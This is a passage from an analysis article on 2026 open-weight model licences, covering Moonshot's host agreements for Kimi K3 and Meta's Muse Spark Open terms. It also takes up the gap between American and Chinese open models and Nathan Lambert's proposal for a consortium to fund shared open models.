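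The agreements also create a legal risk. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that US courts might treat downloading open weights as an exchange of information, which the government would find hard to prohibit. Interconnected points out that a contract with Moonshot is much easier to block. If the US government sanctioned Moonshot, American hosts with such contracts would probably have to stop serving K3, even though they already had the weights.

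Meta has restricted Muse Spark Open in similar ways. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that companies deploying the model need a separate licence if their whole business makes more than $20 million a month. That is $240 million a year, 12 times Moonshot's threshold. Products must also display "Built with Muse", and users must accept rules on what they do with the model. These conditions extend to the model's outputs, so it's unclear whether another developer can safely train on those outputs. Meta allows internal research and applications.

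The day after Meta released the weights, all five hosts in the price list *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. The hosts may have agreed terms with Meta, or they may have matched each other at launch. Their prices would have to stay identical for longer to be good evidence about the licence.

Lambert expects many companies to ignore parts of the licence, and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Almost nobody followed the display rules in earlier Llama and Kimi licences. So far, licences haven't determined which models people use. But these clauses are aimed at large hosts, which have more to lose from a lawsuit than hobbyists do.

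### The return of American open weights

Meta's release also reversed its own policy. Meta had been the best-known American supporter of open weights until earlier in 2026, when it launched the first Muse Spark as a closed model, a change that *Life After Llama* describes. Muse Spark Open came out on 15 October, in the same week as Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western one other than these two. He estimates that the two releases roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models.

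Muse Spark Open was still behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which had come out two to three months earlier. Lambert nevertheless expects many people to use it, because Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and ability. Amazon added Ergo on 1 December.

Meta still keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already moved on to version 1.3. An open release like this loses a company few sales, because customers who want its best model still have to pay. Meta's open models will trail its closed ones for as long as it follows this policy.

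### Who would pay for the next open model

Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, which Lambert wrote before Meta's release, predicts that fewer and fewer companies will publish models close to the frontier. Training such a model is starting to cost billions of dollars, and a company that gives it away loses much of the revenue that could pay for the next one. He expects Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai to show financial strain within a few years if they keep their current strategy. Many companies would still publish small models that customers can adapt.

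Nvidia has the best reason to keep paying for open models, because they encourage people to buy its chips. But Lambert can imagine it cutting its funding if, for instance, its models began to compete with its biggest customers or those customers started making their own chips. Nvidia might also keep its best model for itself.

His solution is a group of companies that pay for shared open models. If a model cost $2 billion, each of 50 members would pay $40 million. Members could influence decisions such as the model's size and get early access to prepare their software.

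Lambert expected this shift to take years. He still thought Reflection would probably release a strong open model in 2026 and Meta might release a new one, and both companies released open models in October. The new licences may be an early sign of the financial pressure he described, as Moonshot and Meta look for ways to get paid without closing their weights completely. Moonshot still publishes its best model, but it now seems to want a share of what hosts earn from it. Meta publishes an older model and keeps its newer, more capable ones closed.

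Lambert admits that a consortium would also be hard to run. One reader of his article objected that every member would race to add private improvements to the shared model, much as companies already do with open-source tools. The members would have to agree on a single design, but Lambert thinks the best models come from companies that fit everything to their own hardware and data.
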